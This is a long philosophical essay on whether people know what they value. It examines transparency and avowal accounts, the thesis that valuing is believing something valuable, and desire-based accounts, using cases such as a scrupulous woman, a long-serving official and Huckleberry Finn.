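Gareth Evans noticed that you can tell whether you think there will be a third world war by thinking about the world, just as you can tell whether you believe it is raining by looking out of the window. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because you seem to look straight through the question about yourself to the question about the world. Moran uses "avowal" more narrowly than most people, only for answers reached this way.

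It is puzzling that this works, since the state of the world is different from the state of your mind. Moran replies that you may answer this way as long as your reasons determine what you believe. A person who concludes that there will be a war thereby believes it, so she needs no evidence about herself. This also explains why her word about her belief counts for more than a friend's, since the friend can weigh the same reasons without settling what she believes.

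"Honesty is valuable, but I don't value it" may be a sad thing to say, but it isn't absurd in the way Moore's sentence is. It would have to be if people answered "Do I value honesty?" by asking whether honesty is worth valuing. Zhang's music lover says much the same of death metal. Moran concedes that a person can think a stick of gum or a trip to Geneva worth wanting without wanting it. Similarly, Bar-On says you may judge that the bulldog in front of you is nothing to be afraid of and still be very scared of it. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, adds that people often know which of several things they want most even when they don't think any of them is best.

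Suppose the official honestly asks himself whether duty matters. He thinks about the damaged records and the public who paid for them, and concludes that duty matters a great deal. His belief about the value of duty is well considered, but a dutiful official, a liar, a self-deceived official and one with mixed motives could all reach it, so he can't tell from it which of them he is.

He might do better to ask whether there is good reason for him to stay. If his reasons determined his decision, answering that question would show him why he made it, but his colleagues doubt that they did. Moran accepts that on painful subjects deliberation may be only "a well-meaning story I tell myself", and that a person loses this kind of authority to the extent that something other than his reasons is influencing him.

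Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that the method may fail even with beliefs, because someone who considers whether a thing is true may form a new belief instead of discovering the one she already had. She can't avoid this by resolving not to draw new conclusions, because she would already have to know which conclusions she had drawn. If the official becomes convinced this evening that his duty is to stay, he may report that conviction correctly and still learn nothing about what he believed over the past ten years.

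The scrupulous woman has a different problem, because she follows the method almost perfectly. She asks whether she misled her colleague, not whether she is anxious, and goes over the facts. Almost any conversation contains something inexact, so she always finds a reason to answer yes. Moran discusses a similar case from the psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, a patient called Mr. A who finds betrayal everywhere and can always support the charge. Moran calls such cases "pathologies of avowal" and mentions the "virtuoso of confession", for whom owning up has become a performance. The woman's confessions needn't be a performance, but her skill in finding things to confess is little evidence of how much she values honesty.

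### The patient who cannot avow her resentment

Some people are in the opposite position, with good evidence that they hold an attitude they can't avow. Moran describes such a case in a passage from *Authority and Estrangement* quoted in *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits*. A patient in analysis is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her, or feels betrayed by another child. The analyst's interpretations and her own reading of the evidence convince her that she has this resentment, so she knows about it much as she might know about a stranger's. But when she asks herself whether the other person did betray her, she answers no, or can't decide.

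Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, shows what someone can't do when they know they have a belief but still repress it. He imagines believing that his sister is deliberately ignoring him, and repressing the belief because it hurts. He tells a visiting cousin how close he and his sister are. When the cousin doubts it, he flies into a rage, and later realises that the rage is a sign that he believes she is ignoring him. He may now know that he has the belief, but as long as he represses it, he can't act for the reason that his sister is ignoring him. He can act only on the fact that he believes it, as his cousin could. He might mention the belief to a therapist, but he wouldn't ring his sister to find out what he had done wrong.

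Similarly, the official's wife could point out that he has postponed leaving three times, kept deputies uninformed and lost his temper whenever anyone mentioned a successor. Persuaded, he might say that he must want to be in charge. But when he asked himself whether being in charge is worth wanting, he might think it vain to want it. He could still ask the board to set a leaving date, just as he would if he had learned the same thing about another man. But he couldn't yet say "I want to stay in charge" as easily as he says "I want lunch".

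His wife could also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her. Kate would presumably find it hard to avow this distrust, because she doesn't have it. We know that Moran's patient is resentful only because Moran stipulates it. In real life, we would expect both someone who represses an attitude and someone who doesn't have it to be unable to avow it.

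### Saying so can help make it so

A third explanation is that people have authority over their attitudes because they are partly responsible for them. Akeel Bilgrami regards beliefs as commitments. Having a commitment, he says, means being prepared to criticise ourselves when we don't live up to it and to try to do better. We couldn't be prepared to do that without believing that we had the commitment, so having it guarantees that we know about it.

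If values are commitments in this sense, nobody has one without knowing it. But many values don't seem to be commitments of this kind. In *The Value of Self-Knowledge*, Cassam argues that a person's conduct can reflect his values and character even if he doesn't know what they are. He imagines Woody, a fastidious teenager who scatters popcorn on the cinema floor to fit in with his friends, but inwardly cringes. Woody can be true to himself just by no longer pretending, even if he doesn't know that he is fastidious. Similarly, Kubala's Rafael could value football all summer and never reproach himself for missing a match.

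Bilgrami's argument also doesn't show that people have every commitment they think they have. For that we need a reason to expect people to come to have the commitments they attribute to themselves. Victoria McGeer, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, points out that people can act on what they say about themselves. Someone who says she wants to go to the beach lets others predict what she will do, and so takes on an obligation to go when she can, or to tell them she has changed her mind. A man who tells his friends that he values punctuality can expect them to tease him when he is late, and may start setting an alarm.

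Baker explains how this could work for desires. The strength of a desire seems to depend on how much it moves someone to act and how intensely she feels about it. But a desire can be strong in one respect and weak in the other, and there is no common scale for combining the two. Suppose a woman would be delighted to find her office clean but won't clean it, and will walk through the rain for a cup of coffee she will barely enjoy. It is hard to say whether she wants the clean office or the coffee more, and there may be no answer.

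If she concludes that she wants the clean office more, she will tend to plan for it and use her willpower to achieve it. Those tendencies are part of wanting something more, so her conclusion helps make itself true. Baker compares her to a judge who has to decide whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers skateboards. The judge may think he is only reporting what the law already is. But if the question was still open, his ruling settles it, because police and other courts will follow it. Deciding what one wants can likewise feel like discovering it.

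Baker takes no position on what valuing is, but the idea applies naturally to a person whose values are unsettled. In the week after the flood, the official may have cared about the archive and enjoyed being indispensable, without clearly valuing one more than the other. If he told himself then that he was there for the archive, that could have helped make it matter more to him. Ten years later, it is probably too late for telling himself this to settle which he values more. Similarly, a judge can decide whether a skateboard is a vehicle, but not whether a lorry is. Baker denies that people are infallible about their desires, though a false judgement may gradually come true if someone keeps acting on it.

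The official has held himself to duty in some ways. He refuses favours to friends and would be ashamed to leave in a crisis, but he never reproaches himself for staying too long. By declaring that he values duty and acting on it in these ways, he may well have made it true that he values it, but that wouldn't make duty his reason for staying.

The woman, by contrast, criticises herself constantly, but Bilgrami's standard also includes trying to do better. If she confesses to her husband but never corrects the people she has misled, she may be committed to being blameless rather than to being honest.

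*Expressing First-Person Authority* uses this kind of responsibility to explain why people trust one another's word. It argues that when a person says she has an attitude, she normally expresses her authority to determine it, which nobody else can do for her. This fits "I'm going to resign" very well but fits statements about values less well, because people can't start to care about something just by deciding to. Callard's aspirant, for example, has to work at caring, perhaps for years.

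### Reading oneself from the evidence

Peter Carruthers agrees with Cassam that people learn about most of their attitudes by interpreting evidence, such as the thoughts and feelings they notice in themselves. One reason to think so is that wanting or valuing something partly consists of being inclined to act, feel and reason in certain ways in many different circumstances. Nobody can observe all of these inclinations through a moment's introspection, so people have to infer them.

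Carruthers goes further than Cassam and proposes that people have a single system for reading minds, which evolved for understanding others and was later used on themselves. It works from what they see, hear and feel, including the words that run through their heads. Gilbert Ryle had earlier described noticing these words as eavesdropping on our own silent monologues. If Carruthers is right, people should misread themselves in much the same ways they misread others, and he cites experiments on confabulation as evidence that they do. Bar-On denies that these experiments could show that self-knowledge and knowledge of others are fully alike.

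An interpretive view easily explains how both the woman and the official could go wrong. She mistakes anxiety for conscience, and he interprets his own record as generously as his friends would. The view also gives some support to taking people's word about their values, because they have access to thoughts and feelings that nobody else can observe. But this is the authority of a witness, which comes from being at the scene, so a wife who has watched the official for thirty years might have more of it than he does on some subjects.

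The main difficulty is that the view seems to make people mere observers of their own minds. Suppose the official asks himself, the night before a board meeting, whether he cares more about the archive or his job. He looks at his record and concludes that he will probably cling to the job. He may be right, but he still has to decide whether to do so, and he avoids that decision if he only predicts what he will do. Moran thinks that someone who could learn about his own attitudes only from this kind of evidence would be alienated from them.

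A defender of interpretation can answer that deciding is different from knowing. The official decides to put the archive first, then finds out from his later feelings and conduct whether he really does. This isn't convincing for intentions, since a man who has decided to resign doesn't have to wait to see what he intends. But it seems right for values. One evening's resolution, however firm, can't show that the official values the archive more than his position. We also don't have to choose one method for everything. Moran thinks both perspectives belong to a person's ordinary relation to himself, and some philosophers now argue that people know different states of mind in different ways.

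### Infallibility, trust and the power to change

A self-deceived person could sincerely say "I value honesty" and be wrong, so people are not infallible about their values. Almost no philosophers now claim that people are infallible about their attitudes in general, and Bar-On, Moran and Baker all allow for error.

Default authority is the weaker claim that others should accept what a person says about her values unless they have a particular reason not to. Both cases are compatible with it, though it covers less than people tend to assume. The woman's husband can doubt her explanation of her checking, and the official's colleagues can doubt his explanation for staying. The colleagues would also have grounds for doubting him if he said power meant nothing to him. But they would need different evidence to reject his claim to value duty, as would her husband to reject her claim to value honesty.

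McGeer thinks we must give people this deference if we are to treat them as rational and responsible. Russell (2017), in *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics*, quotes her but doubts that it is always disrespectful to question someone's account of herself. Russell's example is Ingmar Bergman's film *Scenes from a Marriage*, which opens with a couple describing themselves to an interviewer. Years later, after separating, they tease each other and are very skeptical of what the other says, which Russell sees as a way of loving each other. The woman's husband could likewise tell her that he knows she cares about honesty but doesn't think the messages are really about that.

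People also have some power to shape what they will value, even if they are wrong about what they value now. The official could set a date for leaving, train a deputy and go. He might come to care more about the archive than about running it, although that wouldn't change why he stayed before. Moran warns that people who take pride in an attitude may start to keep it up for the sake of the pride, so the official would do well not to make too much of his sacrifice. If the woman declared more often that she values honesty, she would probably only have more to check. She could send her colleague a short correction and leave the rest of the day's conversations alone.

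## Why can values not simply be beliefs about value?

The official could easily answer his colleagues if valuing something were only a matter of believing it is valuable. He believes that duty is important, and even the people who suspect his motives don't doubt this. If valuing duty takes nothing more, he values it, whatever his reasons for repeatedly postponing his retirement. The scrupulous woman could settle the question about honesty just as quickly.

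Two theories would give them this answer, and they are easy to confuse. Let S be any person and *x* anything she might value.

Thesis A: S values *x* if and only if S believes that *x* is valuable.

Thesis B: S values *x* if and only if S believes that S values *x*.

Under thesis A, valuing something means believing that it is valuable, which is a belief about the thing, while under thesis B it means believing that you value it, which is a belief about yourself. The two theses give different results for the music lover who respects death metal but has decided it isn't for her. She believes the genre is valuable, so she values it under thesis A. But she doesn't believe that she values it, so under thesis B she doesn't.

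### Believing that one values something

Thesis B makes it impossible, by definition, to be wrong about whether one values something. People come close to this thesis when they insist that nobody else can tell them what they care about. Suppose a man says he values an old school friendship, but he never calls and feels relieved when the friend cancels dinner. If he believes that he values the friendship, then according to thesis B he does, regardless of his conduct and feelings.

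On thesis B, nobody could discover such a mistake afterwards, either. A student who leaves her debating society might say, "I thought I cared about debating, but I only liked the people." Thesis B implies that this can't be true, because she cared about debating for as long as she thought she did. She can only have noticed that she stopped caring. Some people who say such things have changed what they value, but it would be strange if a definition guaranteed that all of them had.

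Even someone who accepts that people are infallible about their values has to explain what people believe when they believe that they value something. Suppose Ann believes that she values opera. According to thesis B, valuing opera is believing that one values opera, so Ann believes that she believes that she values opera. This still contains the word "values", and if we replace it again, Ann believes that she believes that she believes that she values opera. We can repeat this forever without learning what it is to value opera.

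Ann needn't think in these terms, just as someone can believe that there is water in a glass without knowing any chemistry. But a theory of water has to explain what is in the glass. Similarly, coins are money partly because people believe that they are, but we can explain what those people believe, which is that others will accept the coins in exchange for goods. Thesis B doesn't explain what people believe when they believe that they value something. Such a belief may help to make itself true, but only if there is something besides the belief for it to bring about.

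### Why philosophers have accepted thesis A

Thesis A avoids both difficulties, because people can misjudge what they believe, and because the belief is about opera or honesty, not about valuing. It also helps explain how valuing something differs from wanting it.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby at bath time, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent with his racquet. Neither sees any value in doing what they want, not even value that other considerations outweigh. Lasting desires can be like this too. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Unlike a celibate man who sees some value in sex but more in celibacy, he doesn't believe he is giving anything up by abstaining.

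Watson explains the difference by tying valuing something to thinking it good. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These form his *valuational system*, which produces his judgements about what to do. His *motivational system* is whatever moves him to act. When the two diverge, as in a kleptomaniac, a person can do what he wants and still not act freely.

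Watson also applies this to attitudes that people pick up from their upbringing. A man raised to think divorce wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it long after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Watson denies that he values staying married, because his judgement no longer supports his feelings. These examples make it plausible that neither wanting something nor feeling guilty about giving it up is enough for valuing it, but they leave open whether believing it good is enough.

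A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service sets out a different argument, from Michael Smith. People's evaluations vary in how confident they are, how well that confidence survives new information, and how important they consider the thing they are evaluating. Someone might be certain that punctuality matters a little, but only fairly confident that the suffering of insects matters enormously. Beliefs can vary in all three ways, since how important something is can be part of what a person believes. Desires vary in strength, both relative to one another and over time, but Smith argues that this isn't enough to capture the differences.

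This is a good reason to think that evaluative judgements are beliefs, but an opponent of thesis A can agree. The dispute is about whether valuing punctuality is the same as judging it valuable. A person can be quite certain that punctuality matters without being punctual or minding when she is late.

Dale Dorsey's account of valuing comes from the theory of well-being. Kelley (2021) explains in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* that Dorsey thinks nothing can be good for a person if she is alienated from it. A recovering addict may want a drug without valuing it, and it would be odd to say that taking it is good for her just because she wants it. Dorsey therefore ties what is good for a person to what she values. He holds that she values something if she would believe, under the right conditions, that it is good for her.

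That is narrower than thesis A, because the belief is about her own good. Dorsey intends it to cover only self-interested valuing, such as the way he values being a philosopher, but not the way he might value the healing of a stranger's broken leg. Dorsey's account could apply to the official's attachment to his career, but not to his attitude to duty if he sees duty as something he owes other people.

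### Lewis's circularity objection

A defender of thesis A still has to explain what someone believes when she believes that honesty is valuable. According to Kubala, David Lewis warned that without such an explanation, an account of this kind risks being circular.

Thesis A can become circular when combined with popular theories of what "valuable" means. Scanlon proposes that to claim that something is valuable is to claim that others also have reason to value it, "as you do". (Scheffler points out that this phrase could mean either that you value it or that you have reason to.) Combined with thesis A, this proposal implies that a person values honesty if and only if she believes that people have reason to value honesty, so the explanation of valuing relies on the idea of valuing. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value, roughly, as something that we would be disposed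 to value under ideal conditions. Combining that definition with thesis A would create the same problem.

Thesis B is itself circular, but a defender of thesis A can avoid circularity by choosing a different theory of value, such as the theory that being valuable is a basic property that nobody can define. She could also accept the circle and argue that it is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* mentions philosophers who say this about some specific values, arguing that a circular account can still explain something. For example, we may learn something about what is shameful from the fact that it merits shame, even if nobody can feel shame without thinking that something is shameful.

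Smith's solution is to explain value in terms of desire. According to Holton, Smith argued, roughly, that what a person values is what she would desire if she were fully rational. Holton's counterexample is the Muggletonians, a religious sect that arose in seventeenth-century England and regarded the path of reason as the path to evil. They thought that full rationality would corrupt a person's desires until he literally became Satan. They therefore believed that they would blaspheme if they were fully rational, but they didn't value blasphemy. Smith and John Bigelow replied that Holton's picture of what Smith meant was too rationalistic.

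Whoever is right about the Muggletonians, a defender of thesis A needs an explanation of "valuable" that doesn't rely on valuing and that fits everyone who has values, including people with unusual theories about reason. It may be possible to find one, so Lewis's objection challenges thesis A but doesn't refute it. The counterexamples are a stronger objection to the thesis.

### Admiring without caring

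Zhang imagines three customers in an ice cream shop. Peter comes in for an ice cream sandwich every Sunday and would be upset if his health forced him to stop. Petra studies the art and culture of desserts and considers herself a connoisseur. Peta eats an ice cream sandwich only because her friends have bet that she would. All three believe that ice cream sandwiches are good because they are delicious, stimulate the brain, and are a better source of vitamins than fruit. If valuing something were only believing it valuable, we couldn't say that Peter values ice cream sandwiches and Peta doesn't, because they have the same beliefs about the sandwiches.

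Most people are like Peta about many things. A woman may think that the cello, Persian miniatures, bell-ringing and protecting peat bogs are all worth people's time, yet never spend an evening on any of them. If asked, she would say they are worthwhile, and she might argue with someone who called bell-ringing pointless. It would still be misleading to list bell-ringing among her values.

Watson came to accept this kind of case. In 1975 he held that "to think a thing good is at the same time to desire it", which would make it hard to admire bell-ringing and be indifferent to it. Kubala reports that by 1987 he thought his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", and that judging something good is not always connected with motivation. Scheffler also rejects thesis A. In the 3:AM interview *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, he counts the belief that a thing is valuable as only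 one of several elements in valuing it.

A defender could reply that people like this don't really believe what they say. Perhaps the woman has only heard that Persian miniatures are wonderful and is repeating it politely. That must be true of some people, but it is much less plausible for the music lover, who has studied death metal and formed her own opinion.

*Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) imagines aliens who behave, feel and think in all the ways one would expect of creatures who rank gold above molybdenum. We could rightly say that they believe gold is more valuable, even if we knew almost nothing about how their minds worked inside. But the same patterns of behavior, feeling and thought also make it true that they value gold more. On this view, believing that one thing is more valuable than another and valuing it more involve almost the same dispositions. *A Dispositionalist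 Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) defends the same general approach, on which to value something is to have a habitual posture towards the world rather than a particular representation or brain structure.

If believing that death metal is valuable partly consists in being drawn to it, the music lover at most half believes it. This would protect thesis A, but mainly by including in the belief the feelings and motives that Scheffler and Kubala say it lacks. It also wouldn't help the official, who wanted to show that he values duty by pointing to his sincere judgement that duty matters. If believing in duty also requires the right feelings and conduct, he still has to show that he has them, as his colleagues asked.

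We also have good reasons to use "belief" more narrowly. The music lover can recommend albums to a friend who likes that kind of music, tell a good band from a bad one, and correct someone who says it is just noise. People normally count that as believing that the music has merit. If they are right, she believes the music is valuable without valuing it, and thesis A is false.

### Guilty pleasures

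Thesis A would also be false if people could value something without believing it valuable. Kubala describes two ways this might happen, which he calls Ignorance and Denial. Rafael thought professional sport was a waste of time when he began following the 2008 football championship in Munich. His case is at first one of Ignorance, because he hasn't noticed how much the football matters to him and so hasn't reconsidered his opinion of it. It becomes one of Denial when somebody points this out and he still says that following football isn't worthwhile.

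Kubala's other example is a person with a favourite trashy television show. He gets excited about it, would be upset if the network cancelled it, and thinks sadness would be the right response. He admits that other trashy shows would probably be more enjoyable or relaxing, but he wants this one, and he can't name anything good about it. Kubala's point is that the viewer isn't ashamed of watching the show, isn't trying to stop, and doesn't think it is bad for him, but doesn't think it is any good either.

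An obvious reply is that the viewer must believe, without realising it, that the show is good. Kubala answers that our only grounds for attributing this belief to him would be his feelings and viewing habits, so any explanation of his valuing the show must start with those. That doesn't seem to follow. If a man walks round a frozen pond, his detour may be our only reason to think he believes the ice is thin, but his belief still explains the detour.

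Kubala argues more convincingly that we have no independent reason to overrule the viewer. The man at the pond would presumably agree that the ice is thin, but the viewer has thought about whether the show is any good and says it isn't. He could be wrong about his own beliefs, but wanting to save a theory is a poor reason to think so.

Kubala also considers the objection that people can't experience their emotions as appropriate unless they believe that the objects of those emotions are good. He replies that we find our anger appropriate when someone insults us, and our sadness appropriate when a friendship ends. But in those cases we think that something bad has happened, so they don't show that delight or excitement can seem appropriate to someone who sees nothing good in its object.

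Perhaps the viewer believes that the show has value for him, even if it has none for the world at large. Kubala thinks this fits a tattered childhood doll better than a television show, because nobody else could have the same relationship to the doll, whereas anyone might become attached to the show. But if the relationship had to be one that nobody else could have, thousands of people couldn't each have a sentimental attachment to the same song.

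The defender's main difficulty is explaining what "valuable for him" means. If it means that the show is good for him, he may well deny that it is. If it means only that the show matters to him, thesis A turns into thesis B, because believing that the show is valuable for him is then just believing that he values it.

Some philosophers are still harder cases because of the theories they hold. Kelley imagines Felicity, who becomes convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She then marries happily, loves her children, becomes an expert pianist and dies at eighty-five with her family around her. Kelley argues that Felicity's life obviously went well for her, although Dorsey's theory of well-being implies that nothing in it could have benefited her after graduate school. Felicity is also a problem for Dorsey's account of valuing, because it is hard to believe that she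 didn't value her marriage.

Someone might suspect that Felicity doesn't really believe her theory, because a woman who lives like this must believe that some things are good for her. Kelley answers that she may just have an *intrinsic desire* for pleasure, meaning that she wants it for its own sake, and may expect marriage to bring it. This would explain why she marries, but it makes her husband sound like a means to pleasure. It would be better to suppose that she wants his company and her children's happiness for their own sake.

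Felicity could still think that her children are valuable in themselves, so she doesn't refute thesis A. A counterexample would have to be someone who believes that nothing is valuable in any way. Kelley mentions the philosopher Bart Streumer, who argues that all normative judgements are false. If a person managed to believe this consistently, thesis A would imply that he valued nothing, not even his friends or the truth of his own theory.

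### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He has learned to think of Jim as Miss Watson's property, so he thinks he is helping to rob her. He sets out in a canoe to report Jim, but when he meets two men looking for runaways, he lets them think there is smallpox on the raft, and they leave. Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong.

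Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous among philosophers in 1974 with *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, which treats it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, she thinks Huck is responding to a moral reason, namely that Jim is a person and not a piece of property. Huck probably couldn't put this reason into words, and he might even deny it. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call such cases *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and in the inverse case, following that judgement would have been worse.

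Arpaly's *Moral Worth* also discusses people who do the right thing without earning our admiration. One example is Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who for a time sews clothes for the poor, sends wood to women in childbirth and speaks in elevated phrases. Flaubert describes her as "indulging" in "excessive charity". Emma would presumably have said that charity was good, and Huck would have said that helping Jim was a sin, but most readers think Huck cares more about Jim than Emma does about the poor.

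Some of Arpaly's critics doubt that Huck believes he is doing wrong. He dwells on what people at home will think of him and on going to hell, but he can fear punishment without believing that he deserves it. When he decides not to betray Jim, he may have arrived at a better idea of what is right. If so, he acts on his evaluative belief, and the story does not count against thesis A. Others accept that he thinks he is doing wrong, but argue that he is only blameless for his mistaken belief and deserves no praise. Still others doubt that he could act for a moral reason without being aware of it.

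Even if Arpaly is right, someone can believe that an action is wrong and also believe that there is something valuable in it. Huck might think that Jim is a loyal friend, that freedom would be good for him, and that helping him get it is still a sin. The case is strong evidence that people's values can differ from their moral verdicts. But it counts against thesis A only if Huck has no belief, however inarticulate, that Jim matters, and Twain's story doesn't settle whether he has one.

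Many philosophers use such cases to argue that a person's true values may be ones she has never endorsed or even noticed. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes this approach and concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves. We can say that Huck cares about Jim without adding that this is the real Huck and that the boy with the guilty conscience is not.

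### Does the official value duty after all?

A defender of thesis A can say that the official does value duty, since he believes in it, but that something else keeps him in his post. On this view, the example shows only that people's values can differ from their motives. Watson's account allows for this, since duty can belong to the official's valuational system while his enjoyment of being in charge belongs to his motivational system.

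This is a good defence, because any account of valuing has to allow for such gaps. The man who never opens his Greek textbook may still value Greek. If people valued only what moved them, nobody could act against her values. The official's statement "I stay out of duty" also explains his conduct, and thesis A implies nothing about why people act as they do. Thesis A might still be true even if his colleagues proved that he stays for the power.

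To answer the defence, a critic needs an official who believes in duty but shows no other sign of valuing it. Suppose he stayed at home during the flood and slept well. He does favours for friends whenever it suits him and isn't bothered by it. When he plans his week, what he owes the public never strikes him as a reason to do anything. If someone asks whether duty matters, he argues thoughtfully and sincerely that it does, much as he did in his university essay. Unlike the man with the Greek textbook, he never winces or resolves to do better.

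It seems wrong to say that the head of the archive values duty but fails to live up to it, because he isn't trying to and doesn't mind failing. If a defender of thesis A insisted that he values it anyway, they would no longer mean by "valuing" what people have in mind when they ask whether he cares about his duty.

She could instead deny that he believes in duty. In 1975 Watson thought that if a supposed evaluation never inclined a person to act in appropriate circumstances, that would be a reason to doubt that it was his evaluation at all. But the man can explain why duty matters, recognise when others neglect it, and spot a bad argument about it. If he lacks the belief, it is hard to say what he is doing when he argues for duty so well and so sincerely.

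The official who slept in the flooded building for a week is different because he has the belief and also many of the feelings and habits that thesis A leaves out. He can therefore count as valuing duty under thesis A and under its rivals, and his staying on for the sake of power gives us no reason to prefer one thesis to another. The same is true of the scrupulous woman if she dislikes deceiving people even when she isn't anxious.

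### What she would believe if she were calm and informed

Some philosophers replace a person's actual beliefs with those she would have in better conditions. Watson's "cool and non-self-deceptive moment" is a modest version of this. Dorsey's version, as Kelley reports it, requires that the person's beliefs about what is good for her be coherent and that she have fully considered what the thing in question is like.

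Suppose a student thinks that being a philosopher would be good for her, but only because she expects fame and fortune. If she knew what the job was like, she would change her mind. On Dorsey's account, then, she doesn't value being a philosopher even now. This seems right, since only the fame and fortune attract her.

Coherence is less helpful. Another student believes that being a philosopher is good for her, but doesn't believe that the activities it consists of are good for her. She could make her beliefs coherent either by giving up on philosophy or by coming to think well of the activities. Coherence doesn't determine which she would do, so we can't use it alone to work out what she values today.

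It is also uncertain whether the beliefs she would have in better conditions describe her present values. Dorsey argues that idealisation can play different roles in such a theory. On one view, which Kelley describes, a person's good depends on the values she would have if she were better informed. Dorsey instead says that it depends on the values she actually has, and that what she would believe under ideal conditions reveals them.

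Facts about the present sometimes depend on what would happen in other conditions. A dry sugar lump is soluble because it would dissolve in water, but an acorn isn't an oak just because it would grow into one. If a good night's sleep or a fact about salaries would change someone's mind, the new belief may well reveal what she cared about all along. If changing her mind would take two years of concerts, she would probably have acquired a new value by then. Once she fully understood a kind of music, Callard's aspirant might believe it was good for her, but for now she struggles to stay interested.

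Panicking at eleven at night, the scrupulous woman thinks it is serious that she told her colleague a five-hour job had taken all day. If she were calm, she might think it trivial. Perhaps she has never valued such exactness, and her panic is only hiding what she thinks. Or perhaps she values it now and would stop after long treatment. She would believe the same thing when calm in either case, so we can't tell from that belief whether she values such exactness now.

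Better conditions also make no difference to people who admire things without caring about them. The music lover has already considered death metal carefully, and nothing suggests that she is confused or upset. Dorsey could say that she doesn't believe death metal is good for her, but that answer works only for self-interested valuing. The man who defends duty thoughtfully but slept well on the night of the flood may also be calm, well informed and perfectly coherent.

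## If values are not beliefs, what are they?

The man who argued well for duty but slept through the flood did not want to do his duty. This suggests that valuing something is a kind of wanting. But people also want things they don't value, such as the next cigarette, so most philosophers who start from wanting add something to it. Others start from feelings, or from the whole pattern of how a person lives. These three groups disagree about what the woman and the official value, and about how people come to be wrong about themselves.

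### Wanting something for its own sake

The simplest of these accounts is that a person values something if she strongly wants it for its own sake. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) quotes Gilbert Harman's view that "valuing is a particular kind of desiring", though Harman admits he can't say what kind.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* gives a detailed theory of such desires. The book is mainly about acting for reasons and about praise and blame, but someone who thinks that valuing is intrinsic desire could borrow the theory. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they don't require that a person approve of a desire or that she would still have it if she were fully rational. They think Huck Finn deserves praise for protecting Jim because he wants everybody to be respected, for its own sake. He wouldn't deserve praise if he only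 wanted never to turn in a friend, since he would then also protect a friend who was planning something dreadful. So it matters exactly what a person wants, for example whether the woman who searches her messages wants honesty or only wants to be blameless.

Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the working of the brain's reward system, which depends on dopamine. They deny that wanting something requires being moved to get it or taking pleasure in it. Someone who tries a new food and finds it rewarding comes to want it, and the desire normally stops growing once it is in proportion to the satisfaction she gets. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing even when they bring almost no pleasure.

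Addicts are the hardest case for the view that valuing something is just wanting it for its own sake. Suppose a father leaves his small children in a freezing car overnight so that he can take cocaine. If he wants the drug more than he wants them to be safe, this view implies that he values cocaine more than his children. Many addicts would be horrified by that description, and it is hard to believe that they are all wrong.

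Arpaly and Schroeder discuss this father because of a related problem about blame. Most people think slightly less badly of him than of a man who did the same thing to watch a football match, but the theory seems to imply that both are equally bad. They reply that the addict's desire is weaker than his behaviour suggests, because much of what he does is habit and the drug creates such high expectations of reward that his cravings are out of proportion to the desire. If they are right, the father may want his children's safety more than he wants cocaine.

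The reviewer is not convinced. People can often stop a tic, which is also a habit, once they notice it, but noticing an addiction doesn't weaken it much. A craving also seems to be just what a strong, unsatisfied desire feels like.

A defender of the desire account could instead count only some desires as valuing. Chris Heathwood, whom Jahn and Beck discuss, distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, which brings enthusiasm. An addict who dreads the next dose may want it only in the first way. But another addict might look forward to his next dose all day and wish he didn't.

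If valuing is intrinsic desire, people can easily be wrong about what they value. They can't observe their own reward systems, so they have to infer their desires from what they do and feel. The woman notices that she spends hours checking for lies and is upset when she finds one. She concludes that she wants honesty, but she would notice the same things if she wanted to be blameless.

### Wanting to want it

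Harry Frankfurt made a different kind of addict famous in 1971. This man wants the drug but hates wanting it, and he would like a different desire to win. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. Lewis, whose theory of value relies on the idea of valuing, uses such desires to explain what valuing is. His definition, in symbols, is:

S values *x* if and only if S desires to desire *x*.

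This explains why the unwilling addict doesn't value the drug. It also explains why people can fail to live up to their values, since someone can want to want a thing without wanting it very much.

The definition needs at least one restriction. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he felt their craving. The doctor wants to want the drug, but only to become a better doctor, and nobody would say he values the drug. We can exclude him by counting only people who want the desire for its own sake.

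Callard's aspirant is harder to exclude. Suppose a man is bored at every string quartet he attends but longs to be someone who loves them. He wants to want to hear quartets, and not as a means to anything else. On Lewis's definition he already values them, so he has nothing left to work towards except valuing them more easily. It seems more accurate to say he values becoming a music lover.

People can also value things without wanting to want them. Svavarsdóttir objects to Lewis with the case of a person who cares a lot about keeping her surroundings clean and neat but doubts that this has much value. Suppose she also wishes she cared less. If she cleans, plans her weekends around it and is delighted by a spotless kitchen, many people would say that she values neatness and regrets that she does.

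Watson objected in *Free Agency* that second-order desires are only more desires. If a desire for cocaine doesn't represent what the addict values just because he has it, we need to know why a desire about that desire should. Adding a third desire in favour of the second would raise the same question.

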